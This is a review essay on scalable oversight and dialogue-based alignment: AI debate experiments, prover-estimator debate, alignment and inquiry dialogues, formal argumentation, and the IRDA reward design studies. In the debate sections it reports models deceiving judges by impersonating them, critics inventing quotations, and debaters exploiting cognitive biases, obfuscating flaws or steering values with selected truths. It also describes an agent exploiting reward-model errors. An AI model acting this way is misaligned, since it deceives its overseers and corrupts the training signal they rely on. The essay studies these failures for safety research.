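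The comparison depends heavily on the choice to have the consultant argue for the wrong answer about half the time. The paper's breakdown implies that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. A consultant that argued for the right answer 70% of the time would therefore have matched debate, if judges had reacted to it in the same way. Debate is most useful when a lone adviser is unreliable and nobody can tell, which is the case that matters for alignment.

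Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group started below chance, so slightly more than half of its gain only brought it up to 50%.

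In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, logical fallacies or sheer length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. Carro and colleagues found an accuracy of 57.6%, and a shift of 8.6 points would eliminate that advantage over chance.

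Liu and colleagues told the models to use these tricks and kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The experiment therefore shows that people are susceptible, but not how often trained debaters would exploit that susceptibility. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. This difference is harder to interpret because the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order.

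Irving and colleagues expected judges to be biased and suggested majority votes as one remedy. Carro and colleagues found some support for this: when they combined the verdicts of small groups and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges. In their study, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, although this may only mean that careful readers look at the evidence.

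### Model judges and actual training

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give, so many experiments use a weaker AI as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, another could agree or disagree, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its answer without a critic, which is a fairer comparison than making a consultant lie.

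Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge also checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, even though the method's theoretical power comes from many turns. Debate's effect also varied widely among Carro and colleagues' model judges. It raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

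Unlike these debaters, those in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) were trained to win debates, using competition-style mathematics problems. A generator wrote a solution, a critic argued that it was wrong, and a weaker judge voted eight times. The generator's reward was the fraction of votes it received, and the critic's was one minus that fraction. The baseline was the same generator and judge without a critic. The correct answers were used only to measure the results.

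Without a critic, the generator learned to deceive the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. This peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, but accuracy stayed there, which is probably more important because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

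The experiment also provides evidence about whether training reaches the honest equilibrium that the theory describes. Irving and colleagues worried about cycles in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies, and are then beaten by a debater that starts lying again. Kenton and colleagues tested generators and critics from different stages of training against each other and saw no clear cycles. Play was fairly stable from about 40% of the way through training.

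However, the debaters' arguments ended up only partly honest. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably deceive the judge unless the rules restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even then, critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, since only attacks earned reward. With a weakened judge, they often invented quotations. The generator still became more accurate, so debate can apparently improve answers even when the arguments are partly dishonest.

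### Flaws that nobody can find

A harder problem remains even if the judge is unbiased and training works. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent has no practical way to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In one example, Alice and Bob debate whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two primes, and a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one. If he challenges the wrong range, Alice wins. If he picks the right one, she divides it into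 ten again. Alice nearly always wins, even though both debaters know that she is lying.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the second debater has to do. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each claim is:

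1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. In the last round, a human judges the claim that remains. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains the size of that error. If it was wrong about the direction, it loses that amount.

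Earlier rounds use the same payment rule, except that they compare the estimator's probabilities from one round to the next. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, for an average of zero. So in these rounds too, the prover can't profit from a flaw it can't locate.

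Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average gains in this way without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can win if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most do. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance. If the only available arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes it less useful but not less safe. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

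With d levels of subclaims, the honest prover is guaranteed an average gain of only 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, whereas the last round alone can change the payoff by up to 1. Reinforcement learning might not detect such a small incentive. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

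### What a verdict says about values

All the experiments above used questions with known answers so that researchers could measure accuracy. Questions about values rarely have known answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments with such questions.

Irving and colleagues' example mixes the two kinds of question. Someone asks where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters can settle the passport question and remind the traveller to consider things like the beaches or the cold. But only the traveller can say how much a warm beach matters to them, and their choice won't show this. If they choose Alaska, they may prefer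 the cold or distrust the passport office. Dialogic RL would ask about these separately, while debate combines them in a single choice.

The photo assistant has the same difficulty. A debater might point out that 400 of the old pictures are from family holidays, which reminds the user of the album they want to make for their sister. The user then rules against deleting them, a better decision than they would have made alone. But as with a thumbs-down, the AI doesn't learn the reason, and it may propose deleting the same pictures next month. If the judge is a paid rater instead of the user, the verdict reflects the rater's values, and the album never comes up.

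Irving and colleagues doubt whether debate would talk people out of mistaken moral views, and suggest testing whether longer debates reduce bias in areas where people tend to give biased answers on their own. But such a test needs an independent way to tell whether a debate corrected people's mistakes or changed their values.

A debater could alter somebody's values without lying. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them to serve a second purpose. In their mathematical model, a debater biases its estimates too slightly to affect the outcome, yet the amount of unrelated information it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, an assistant could win every debate about storage with accurate figures and still leave the user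 thinking of old photos as clutter. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small biases that persist across rounds. This limits the strategy they studied, but it gives the judge more work and does not control everything else a debater can convey by choosing among true statements.

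## Alignment dialogues and inquiry dialogues

A debate verdict shows which answer a person picked but not why. Other researchers have designed conversations in which people give their reasons. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) present *AI Alignment Dialogues* as the first proposal to approach alignment through dialogue. It considers support agents, such as apps that help people exercise or eat better. When the agent's help stops fitting the user's life, the user and the agent talk about it.

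In their example, a user called John tells his agent when he would ideally exercise and asks it to remind him. After a while he goes off the schedule and says so. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation to exercise. John says no, he just wants more variety, and asks it to add swimming and make its suggestions more random.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of alignment. The right-hand column adapts them to John:

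| What has to match | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent's support and what the user needs or wants | The agent suggests a run when John would rather swim |
| The agent's model of the user and the user's view of themselves | The agent takes John for someone who likes routine |
| What the user does and what they wish they did | John wants to exercise but stays on the sofa |

The dialogues mainly target the first, which is the broadest. The agent can't observe John's thoughts directly, so it has to rely on him to find out about the other two. A mismatch can arise because the agent reasons badly, because it misunderstood John from the start, or because something has changed. For example, it may be raining, John may be tired, or he may have new goals.

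Either side can start the conversation. John might complain, or the agent might notice that he has skipped several sessions. They first discuss the immediate problem, and the agent may offer to move the session or try to persuade John to go anyway. If necessary, the agent then asks what matters to him more generally. It records his answers in an explicit model that links his goals, values and habits, which should help it avoid similar mistakes later.

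### Why behaviour is not enough

People who use a support agent want to change what they do, so Chen and colleagues argue that records of their behaviour are a poor source for the agent's goals. More records may not help. Suppose John skips 70% of his runs. He may be tired and welcome a push, or he may no longer want to run. If he would skip 70% in either case, the agent can't tell which is true from a year of records, but it could find out by asking him one question.

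They also argue that conversation is more transparent. A user can't easily see how months of step counts led to a piece of advice, but can see and correct a statement such as "you prefer a fixed routine".

Their argument about manipulation is weaker. They cite Marijn Sax, who warns that the techniques health apps use to personalize advice can also steer people towards what serves the provider. Chen and colleagues reply that manipulation bypasses a person's decision-making, so an agent that engages with users openly should be less manipulative. But an agent can ask leading questions openly, and one that knows John's values is better able to persuade him. Persuasion is even part of the design, since the agent may try to talk him into a run.

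The design also leaves open whether the agent should follow what John wants tonight or what he wants in the long run. A conversation can reveal a conflict between the two, but someone still has to decide which should take priority.

### What people made of the dialogues

Chen and colleagues held two online focus groups with 13 adults, whose average age was 26. The participants read six scenarios about exercise and diet, each with a fictional user and one or two scripted dialogues, and discussed which they preferred. In one scenario the agent gave the right support by accident, and in another it was deliberately pushy.

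Participants cared a great deal about wording. They felt that the phrase "cheat meal" implied wrongdoing and that a "bland diet" to make up for one sounded like a punishment. They wanted the agent to show empathy, suggest alternatives and explain its advice. They disagreed about how often it should ask. One person wanted it to ask about exercise every time, even on tiring days, while another wanted it to reschedule without asking.

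Participants tended to react badly when the agent asked about values. This is the most awkward finding for the proposal, because these questions are supposed to supply what behaviour can't show. Two dialogues ended with the agent asking whether convenience was also important, so that it could register this, and one participant couldn't see the point of the question. Chen and colleagues don't know whether such questions are too abstract, too personal or just badly timed. If people won't engage with them, the agent can collect only requests like "add swimming", which a settings menu could also collect.

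Participants also often asked why the system didn't simply learn from their behaviour. Chen and colleagues suspect a three-way trade-off, in which tracking people reduces their privacy, questioning them takes effort on their part, and an agent that does neither is likely to get things wrong.

The study is a good way to discover objections, but it can't show how common they are or whether the dialogues improve alignment. The participants didn't use a working agent, and they judged conversations about somebody else's schedule. People might also feel differently about friendly check-ins after having many of them.

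### Reasoning towards an answer that neither side has

John knows what he wants as soon as the agent asks, but in harder decisions the user may not have an answer yet. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes inquiry dialogues for such decisions, in which people and AI systems reason jointly and neither has to know the answer at the start.

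In a persuasion dialogue, one party tries to get the other to accept a claim, while in an inquiry the parties look for a proof that neither could construct alone. Suppose the user with the full phone knows that an old laptop holds copies of everything from before 2020, and the assistant knows that 800 of the photos date from 2018. They need both facts to conclude that those 800 photos have copies elsewhere.

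Persuasion and inquiry dialogues need different rules. In persuasion, each party builds its own arguments and doesn't attack them. In an inquiry, the parties can build a single argument together, and either can attack its own arguments if it finds a flaw. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that most formal work on argument dialogues is about persuasion, so much of the theory they need doesn't exist yet.

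Unlike debate, an inquiry doesn't reward either party for exposing the other's false claims. The proposal assumes that both parties are honest and raise every point the rules allow. Bezou-Vrakatseli et al. consider this reasonable because the parties share a goal. That seems fair for two colleagues, but when one party is an AI whose honesty is in doubt, the assumption takes for granted much of what alignment is supposed to achieve.

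### How one argument reverses a decision

In everyday reasoning, a good reason to do something may stop being good enough when we learn more, whereas in classical logic a new premise never removes a conclusion that already follows. Formal argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung put into its standard abstract form in 1995, models everyday reasoning by tracking which arguments can be defended against objections.

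An argument leads from premises to a claim. It attacks another argument if, for example, their claims contradict each other. The attack succeeds, and counts as a defeat, unless the attacked argument is the stronger of the two according to some ranking. Timotheus Kampik, in a chapter of *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), gives the usual definitions of a set of arguments that someone can reasonably accept. With defeats in place of attacks, they are:

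- A set is *conflict-free* if no argument in it defeats another argument in it.
- A conflict-free set is *admissible* if it defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members.
- An admissible set is *preferred* if nobody can add further arguments to it and still have an admissible set.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the example of an assistant that offers its user a week in Dubai or Miami. The user chooses Miami and, when the assistant asks why, cites Amnesty International on labour practices in Dubai. To see a decision reverse, suppose instead that Dubai is cheaper and the user is leaning towards it. There are four possible arguments:

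- **D:** Book Dubai, which has the right weather and costs less.
- **M:** Book Miami, which has the right weather.
- **C:** Don't book Dubai, because Amnesty International reports unethical labour practices there.
- **F:** The report doesn't apply to this hotel, because an independent audit found that it treats its workers well.

D and M attack each other, since the user can take only one of the holidays. The lower price makes D the stronger argument, so D defeats M but not vice versa.

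| Arguments so far | Defeats | Preferred set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M | D defeats M | {D} | Dubai |
| D, M, C | D defeats M, C defeats D | {M, C} | Miami |
| D, M, C, F | D defeats M, C defeats D, F defeats C | {D, F} | Dubai |

Argument C reverses the decision by defeating the only argument that ruled out Miami, although C itself contains nothing in favour of Miami. F reverses the decision again by defeating C. If the two holidays cost the same, D and M would defeat each other. Both {D} and {M} would then be preferred sets, and the user would have to choose between them.

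If three arguments defeat each other in a circle, the only preferred set is empty, although some other definitions would let the user accept any one of the three. The choice of definition can therefore affect what the AI recommends.

### The moves in an inquiry

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use templates called argument schemes to decide what someone can usefully say next. One scheme is for arguing that an action, in certain circumstances, achieves a goal and so promotes a value. It comes with sixteen critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are real and whether the action harms some other value. The user who objects to Dubai's labour practices is raising the question about harm to another value.

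If the user says only that Dubai has unethical labour practices, the argument is incomplete. The assistant should ask for the evidence or help find it, and until one of them supplies it, the objection doesn't count against Dubai. The parties can test a complete argument by playing a game in which a proponent states it and an opponent attacks it. They take turns, and the argument is justified if the proponent can answer every attack.

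Ideally, such a dialogue would be sound and complete, meaning that it establishes a claim exactly when the claim follows from everything the parties have contributed. The outcome would then not depend on who argues more skilfully. But this would guarantee only the reasoning, so if the audit in argument F is fake, the dialogue would still conclude that the user should go to Dubai.

In another of their examples, which involves a deeper conflict of values, a person proposes making abortion illegal and appeals to the right to life. The AI asks about a woman's right to choose, the person answers that the right to life takes precedence, and the AI asks why. Under the proposed rules, the person's original claim doesn't stand again until they give a reason for that ranking. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues acknowledge that people typically can't resolve conflicts between rights this way, and in their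 example the discussion moves on to consequences. The AI might also ask about the death penalty. If the person supports it, the AI can point out the contradiction, and the person might restrict the right to life to people who haven't killed.

The AI is meant to explore the issue with the user, not to persuade them. This may be hard because the AI chooses which questions to ask. Someone who hears only challenges to their position may well become less sure of it, even if every challenge is fair. Demanding further reasons is also questionable when the purpose is to learn what people value. A person who firmly ranks one right above another but can't say why has already told the AI something important about their values.

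All this is a research plan that nobody has tested as a whole. Some parts exist, including sound and complete dialogue systems that handle incomplete arguments. Other systems handle reasoning about preferences and values, but as of 2024 nobody had combined the two. In preliminary tests, language models could recognize argument schemes but confused similar ones. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so the missing theory is probably now the bigger obstacle.

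### Arguing until the user understands

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, built and tested an argument dialogue to help the user understand the AI. The user can query a claim, the AI can support it, and both can refute the other's statements. Either party says "understand" when they have nothing left to add. Vasileiou and colleagues chose that word over "agree" because a user can understand a decision and still think it is wrong.

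They prove that every such dialogue ends, since both parties know a finite number of things and can't repeat a move. They also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds. The user starts with a rough picture of what the AI knows, and success means that the AI's conclusion follows from this picture once the user has added the AI's premises and dropped whatever conflicts with them. This result is weaker than it sounds because the theorem assumes that the user makes these changes, and a real user may not.

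In their experiment, 97 people tried to work out why a home robot had lost its internet connection. One group read a single explanation, and the other could also pick from four prepared questions:

| | Single explanation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 |
| Correct answers out of 4 | 0.30 | 2.60 |
| Satisfaction out of 5 | 2.94 | 3.57 |

The difference in understanding is very large, but a score of 0.30 is suspiciously low, since guessing on questions with four options would give an average of 1. The single explanation probably left out much of what the test covered, so the result may reflect how much information people received more than the benefits of arguing. Within the dialogue group, those who asked more than one question averaged 3.02 correct answers, compared with 1.18 for those who asked only one. However, participants chose how many questions to ask, so the more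 motivated ones may have done better anyway.

A user who understands why an AI assistant plans to delete some photos is better able to stop it. But this dialogue doesn't change the assistant's knowledge or goals, even if the user has found a mistake.

### When a word means different things

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) considers requests that the user and the AI interpret differently, whereas John and his agent at least agree on what swimming is. For example, a user asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old", imagining bold shapes and very little text. The AI produces bright colours and cartoons, which fit the request equally well. If the user then asks for something less childish, the AI might remove the cartoons or tone down colours that the user liked.

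Subramonyam and colleagues describe each side's interpretation as a frame. It includes the attributes that matter (such as colour and the amount of text), the preferred value of each, how they depend on each other, any constraints, and which attributes matter most. An alignment game is a series of moves that find and repair differences between the two frames. The user can intervene at three points:

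| What the user changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The information the AI starts from | People will see the poster from across a school hallway |
| How the AI thinks about the task | Think of a children's museum, not a birthday party |
| The frame itself | Readability matters more than novelty |

A user who knows only that something feels wrong should first find out where the frames differ, perhaps by comparing two versions. They can then correct that point and check that the parts they liked are still there. The game ends when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task.

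This standard is more practical than the shared vocabulary in dialogic RL, where one misunderstood term could spoil the answer to a formal question. But it relies on someone noticing which differences matter. Suppose the user calls photos "old" when they no longer care about them, but the assistant takes the word to mean photos taken more than two years ago. They may agree about the first 300 photos, and the user may notice the difference only when the assistant deletes photos of family holidays.

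The frame on the screen is also an unreliable account of what goes on inside the model. Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the frame as a working description that both sides can edit. A user could therefore correct every line of it and still get cartoons, unless the developers make sure the frame controls the output.

The framework grew out of a literature review and more than 200 hours of discussion, and its effectiveness is untested. Subramonyam and colleagues describe how it could apply to problems that other researchers had reported with three existing tools. One of these is a quiz generator that had trouble identifying the important parts of a textbook. They suggest that a teacher could inspect and change what the AI counts as important. They acknowledge that such examples don't prove that the moves would have worked, or even that they identified the real cause.

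### Users who help set an AI's values

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, began with the problems people encounter. They asked 12 people from various disciplines who use language models for research to keep a diary of answers that didn't fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours each, the participants then discussed which of their values were at stake and designed ways to respond.

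Some entries were about plain errors, such as invented sources. Others involved values more directly. One participant asked broadly about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another, planning mental health research, was told that leaving out people in crisis would make the study less faithful to lived experience. The participant considered this advice ethically problematic.

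Values rarely came up until something went wrong, and participants often struggled to connect a bad answer to a value and then to a design. Chen and colleagues' focus groups also struggled with abstract questions about values. Asking what was wrong with a particular answer may therefore work better than asking people what they value.

The participants imagined several roles for themselves. They wanted to adjust the model's behaviour, for example with sliders that trade one value against another. They also wanted to see where its answers came from, and one person designed a world map that would have revealed the American bias in the slavery material. Others proposed sharing good prompts or setting daily limits on use. Some saw not using the model at all as a legitimate response, an option that designs built around conversation can easily overlook.

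Arzberger and colleagues question whether text is the right medium. Values are often tacit, and in a chat window people have to put them into words. This is a serious objection to alignment through dialogue, although the workshops also relied heavily on talking. Participants needed pictures, metaphors and a facilitator to get as far as they did. The approach also asks people to do unpaid work on somebody else's product. Arzberger and colleagues therefore want participation to be optional and developers to remain responsible for harm.

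The workshops show what a small group of researchers would like to have. Arzberger and colleagues did not build any of the designs, so they can't say whether the designs would make a model behave better.

### From a conversation to a policy

After a successful dialogue, the agent has a better model of its user, a set of arguments that survived criticism, or a corrected interpretation of a word. It still needs a policy, and most of the proposals don't explain how to derive one from these results. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) is an exception, since its dialogue produces a reward model that can later be used to train an agent.

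The step is harder than it looks because people seldom say how much something matters. John asks for more variety. Suppose his agent can schedule either three runs a week or a run, a swim and a bike ride. On average, he would complete 2.4 of the three runs, but only 2.0 sessions of the mixed schedule because the pool is far away. Let the reward be the number of completed sessions plus w for each different activity on the schedule. The runs are worth 2.4 + w and the mixed schedule is worth 2.0 + 3w, so the mixed schedule is better only if w is greater than 0.2. The agent can infer from John's request that w is positive, but that isn't enough to choose between the schedules.

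Formal arguments have the same limitation. Argument C defeats the case for Dubai whether the holiday there is 50 or 2,000 euros cheaper. The user might change their mind at some price, and they might or might not object to changing planes in Dubai next year. An agent meant to learn from the conversation has to guess or ask again.

Developers of an agent built on a language model can skip training and instead add the result of the conversation to the model's instructions. Arzberger and colleagues mention this option, along with steering the model's internal activity as it writes and filtering several candidate answers. They warn that without some such mechanism, the controls they describe could be just for show. These methods make the gap easier to bridge than it was for earlier systems, but none of the studies of John's agent, the holiday assistant, the poster or the research assistants tested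 whether an AI then acted as its user had asked.

An agent that remembers what users tell it can also treat a one-time exception as a lasting preference. *SPEAR* (2026) describes a user whose company payment account is unavailable and who lets an agent charge a personal card "this time". If the agent suggests the card again and the user keeps accepting because it is convenient, the exception becomes a habit, and the user ends up lending money to their employer. The user agreed each time, but inferring a lasting preference from those answers repeats the mistake of inferring what people want from what they do. *SPEAR* recommends that users be able to inspect and edit the preferences and permissions an agent has stored, and that the agent give them chances to reconsider.

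## Building a reward model from a reflective conversation

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) builds a reward model from a conversation. A user names a value that an AI agent should follow and discusses examples of the agent's behaviour with a language model, and the system turns that discussion into a scoring rule. Researchers at the University of Waterloo first described IRDA in 2024, in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) is a shorter account with the same main results.

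They object to the usual practice of fitting one reward model to everybody's feedback, because it resolves disagreements implicitly and tends to override minority views. A separate model for each person could guide a personal assistant. When a decision affects many people, developers could combine their models by an explicit rule. But one person won't supply thousands of ratings, so the system has to learn each model from a few examples.

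### From a word to a reward

The running example is a game on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four orchards. Each of four agents owns one orchard but can walk into the others. The user watches a blue agent, which earns points for picking apples and nothing for picking up garbage. Two of the other three agents stand still and one moves around. The user types "I would like the agent to act respectfully".

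The system starts with a pool of more than 1,000 recordings of the agent's behaviour, which can come from a simulator in which the agent moves at random. It turns each recording τ into a list of numbers φ(τ) that gives the positions of agents, apples and garbage at every step. A standard method called k-means clustering then sorts the recordings into k groups of similar ones. From each group, the system shows the user the most typical recording, which is the one with the smallest value of

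‖φ(τ) − μᵢ‖

where μᵢ is the average of group i. The user therefore sees k quite different games instead of k versions of the same one. But the numbers describe positions, not what an action means to anyone. Two games that differ only in whose apple the agent took on the last step would probably land in the same group, and the user would see at most one of them.

For each recording, the user says in one to three sentences whether the agent acts respectfully and why. A language model receives these answers along with the games, converted into grids of text (M for the main agent, A for an apple, G for garbage). It guesses which features the user relies on and suggests others. In the paper's example, it guesses that the user cares about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests also considering whether the agent helps to pick up garbage or steals apples from other agents. The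 user replies to the guess and the suggestions, and can explain the first recordings again.

The suggestions can bring up something that none of the recordings showed. They are also meant to make people think harder. The design draws on a framework by Rowanne Fleck and Geraldine Fitzpatrick, in which deeper reflection goes beyond explaining an event to considering other perspectives and questioning one's own assumptions.

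Once the user is happy with their definition, the language model judges a second pool of recordings. For each one it gives a probability p₁ to the verdict "respectful" and p₀ to "disrespectful", and its uncertainty is

U(τ) = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

U is 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.9 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. The system asks the user about the recording with the highest U, adds the answer to the conversation, and repeats this until U is below a set threshold for every recording. This finds only the cases in which the model is uncertain. For example, if the user thinks it is fine to enter the orchard of someone who entered theirs first, but has never said so, the model may give the wrong verdict a probability of 0.99, and the system may never ask about it. U also ignores whether the answer would change what the agent does, which matters if every question takes the user's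 time.

The finished reward model is the language model itself, with its weights unchanged, prompted with a description of the game, the whole conversation and a new recording. It reasons in writing, then gives a reward of 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀, and 0 otherwise. Minae Kwon and colleagues had already used a language model as a reward function in this way, prompting it with a handful of explained examples, and IRDA adds the two-way conversation.

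Scoring whole recordings was useful because some participants cared about whether the agent picked up garbage *before* it picked an apple, which a reward for single states and actions can't capture. A score of 0 or 1 is still crude, since it can't represent someone who has no preference. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a later method for simulating one person's judgments with a language model, first predicts whether the person has a preference, and only then which option they prefer.

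### The same behaviour, scored for two people

Take two invented users. For Nina, a respectful agent stays in its own orchard, and nothing else matters. One real participant used exactly this rule. Omar doesn't mind visits. He thinks a respectful agent deals with garbage before it picks apples, and never takes apples from others. Their conversations lead to different rewards for the same recordings:

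| What the blue agent does | Nina's reward | Omar's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clears its own garbage, then picks its own apples | 1 | 1 |
| Picks its own apples and leaves its garbage lying there | 1 | 0 |
| Enters a neighbour's orchard, removes garbage and takes nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Enters a neighbour's orchard and takes apples | 0 | 0 |

A single reward model for both Nina and Omar can match at most six of these eight verdicts, however much data it has. Separate models could match all eight. They would produce different agents, since Nina's agent would never leave home and Omar's might clean up the whole grid.

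The real participants differed at least as much. The researchers found 12 features in the conversations of 21 people, and some people used seven of them. Only one pair of participants used the same set. On average, two people shared about 36% of the features that either of them used. When everyone judged the same 50 recordings, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.336, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

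### What the two studies found

In the first study, those 21 participants talked with the system about respect for an average of 16 minutes. To save time, the researchers allowed each person only one chance to revise their explanations and one round of questions about uncertain cases. Seven people chose to revise. Participants then judged the 50 recordings, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the reward models.

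The second study had nine participants and used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must stay on course or swerve. Each choice harms a different group, which may include children, older people or animals. Eight of the nine participants considered how many would die, and eight considered whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

The main baseline was a language model that received examples with explanations but no reflective conversation. The researchers also trained small neural networks on up to 30 verdicts from each person, either separately for each person or with everyone's verdicts pooled. The respect figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful recordings, so guessing scores 50%.

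| Reward model | Respect (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 verdicts | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's verdicts | 48% | 77% |

In the respect study, IRDA beat the language-model baseline by 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two scores, gave p = 0.002. In the car study, which had nine participants, the gain was 12 points, with an interval of 4 to 27 and p = 0.05. That is about 13 correct predictions out of 20 instead of 10 or 11. The 2024 paper calls the car result significant, but the 2025 version does not.

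The two versions also describe the baseline differently. In the 2024 version, it had only the varied examples that people explained before they reflected, while in the 2025 version it also had examples chosen because the model was uncertain about them. The figures are identical, so it isn't clear which description fits them. If the 2024 description is right, some of the gain may come from IRDA's extra, well-chosen example rather than from reflection.

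The comparison with neural networks is less favourable to IRDA than the claim of sample efficiency suggests. IRDA needed only four examples per person in the respect study and six in the car study, but people can label examples quickly. Based on average labelling times, 30 verdicts took about 8 minutes in the first study and 7 in the second, while the conversations took 16 and 18. IRDA was 9 points more accurate than a person's own network in the respect study but 14 points less accurate in the car study, where the conversation took more than twice as long as the labelling. The network's task was easier in the car study because its input was 26 numbers that described each dilemma in roughly the terms people use, such as who would be hit and whether they were crossing legally. A network that had to read images of the dilemmas reached 67% accuracy on one person's verdicts, about the same as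 IRDA.

Blair and colleagues read the pooled network's 48% as a sign that people's definitions of respect really differ, since it had 21 times as much data as the individual networks. This conclusion seems too strong, because everyone judged the same recordings and the extra data was only more opinions about the same few dozen games. People also agreed more often than chance, so a network that had learned the majority view should have scored above 50%. The differences between the features people mentioned are better evidence that their definitions differ. Still, Blair and colleagues' recommendation to use individual models where people disagree and pool data where they mostly agree makes sense.

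According to the 2024 paper, GPT-4 Turbo guessed people's reasons, while the 2025 version says the system used GPT-3.5. Both are far behind current models, which would probably predict people's verdicts better from the same conversations. Newer models would also improve the baseline, so these studies don't show how much reflection would add today.

### From predicting verdicts to training an agent

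These figures all measure how well a model predicts a person's verdicts. The researchers did not train an agent on any of the reward models, so they did not test whether its user would consider its behavior respectful. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* acknowledges this and cites Kwon and colleagues, who found that trained agents were about as accurate as the reward models used to train them.

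That may not hold for a reward model that is wrong about a third of the time. Suppose half of all recordings are disrespectful and the model misjudges 32% of each kind. Then 32% of the behaviour it rewards is disrespectful. An agent that also earns points for apples would have a reason to seek out these mistakes, because a raid the model misjudges as respectful brings in more apples than staying at home.

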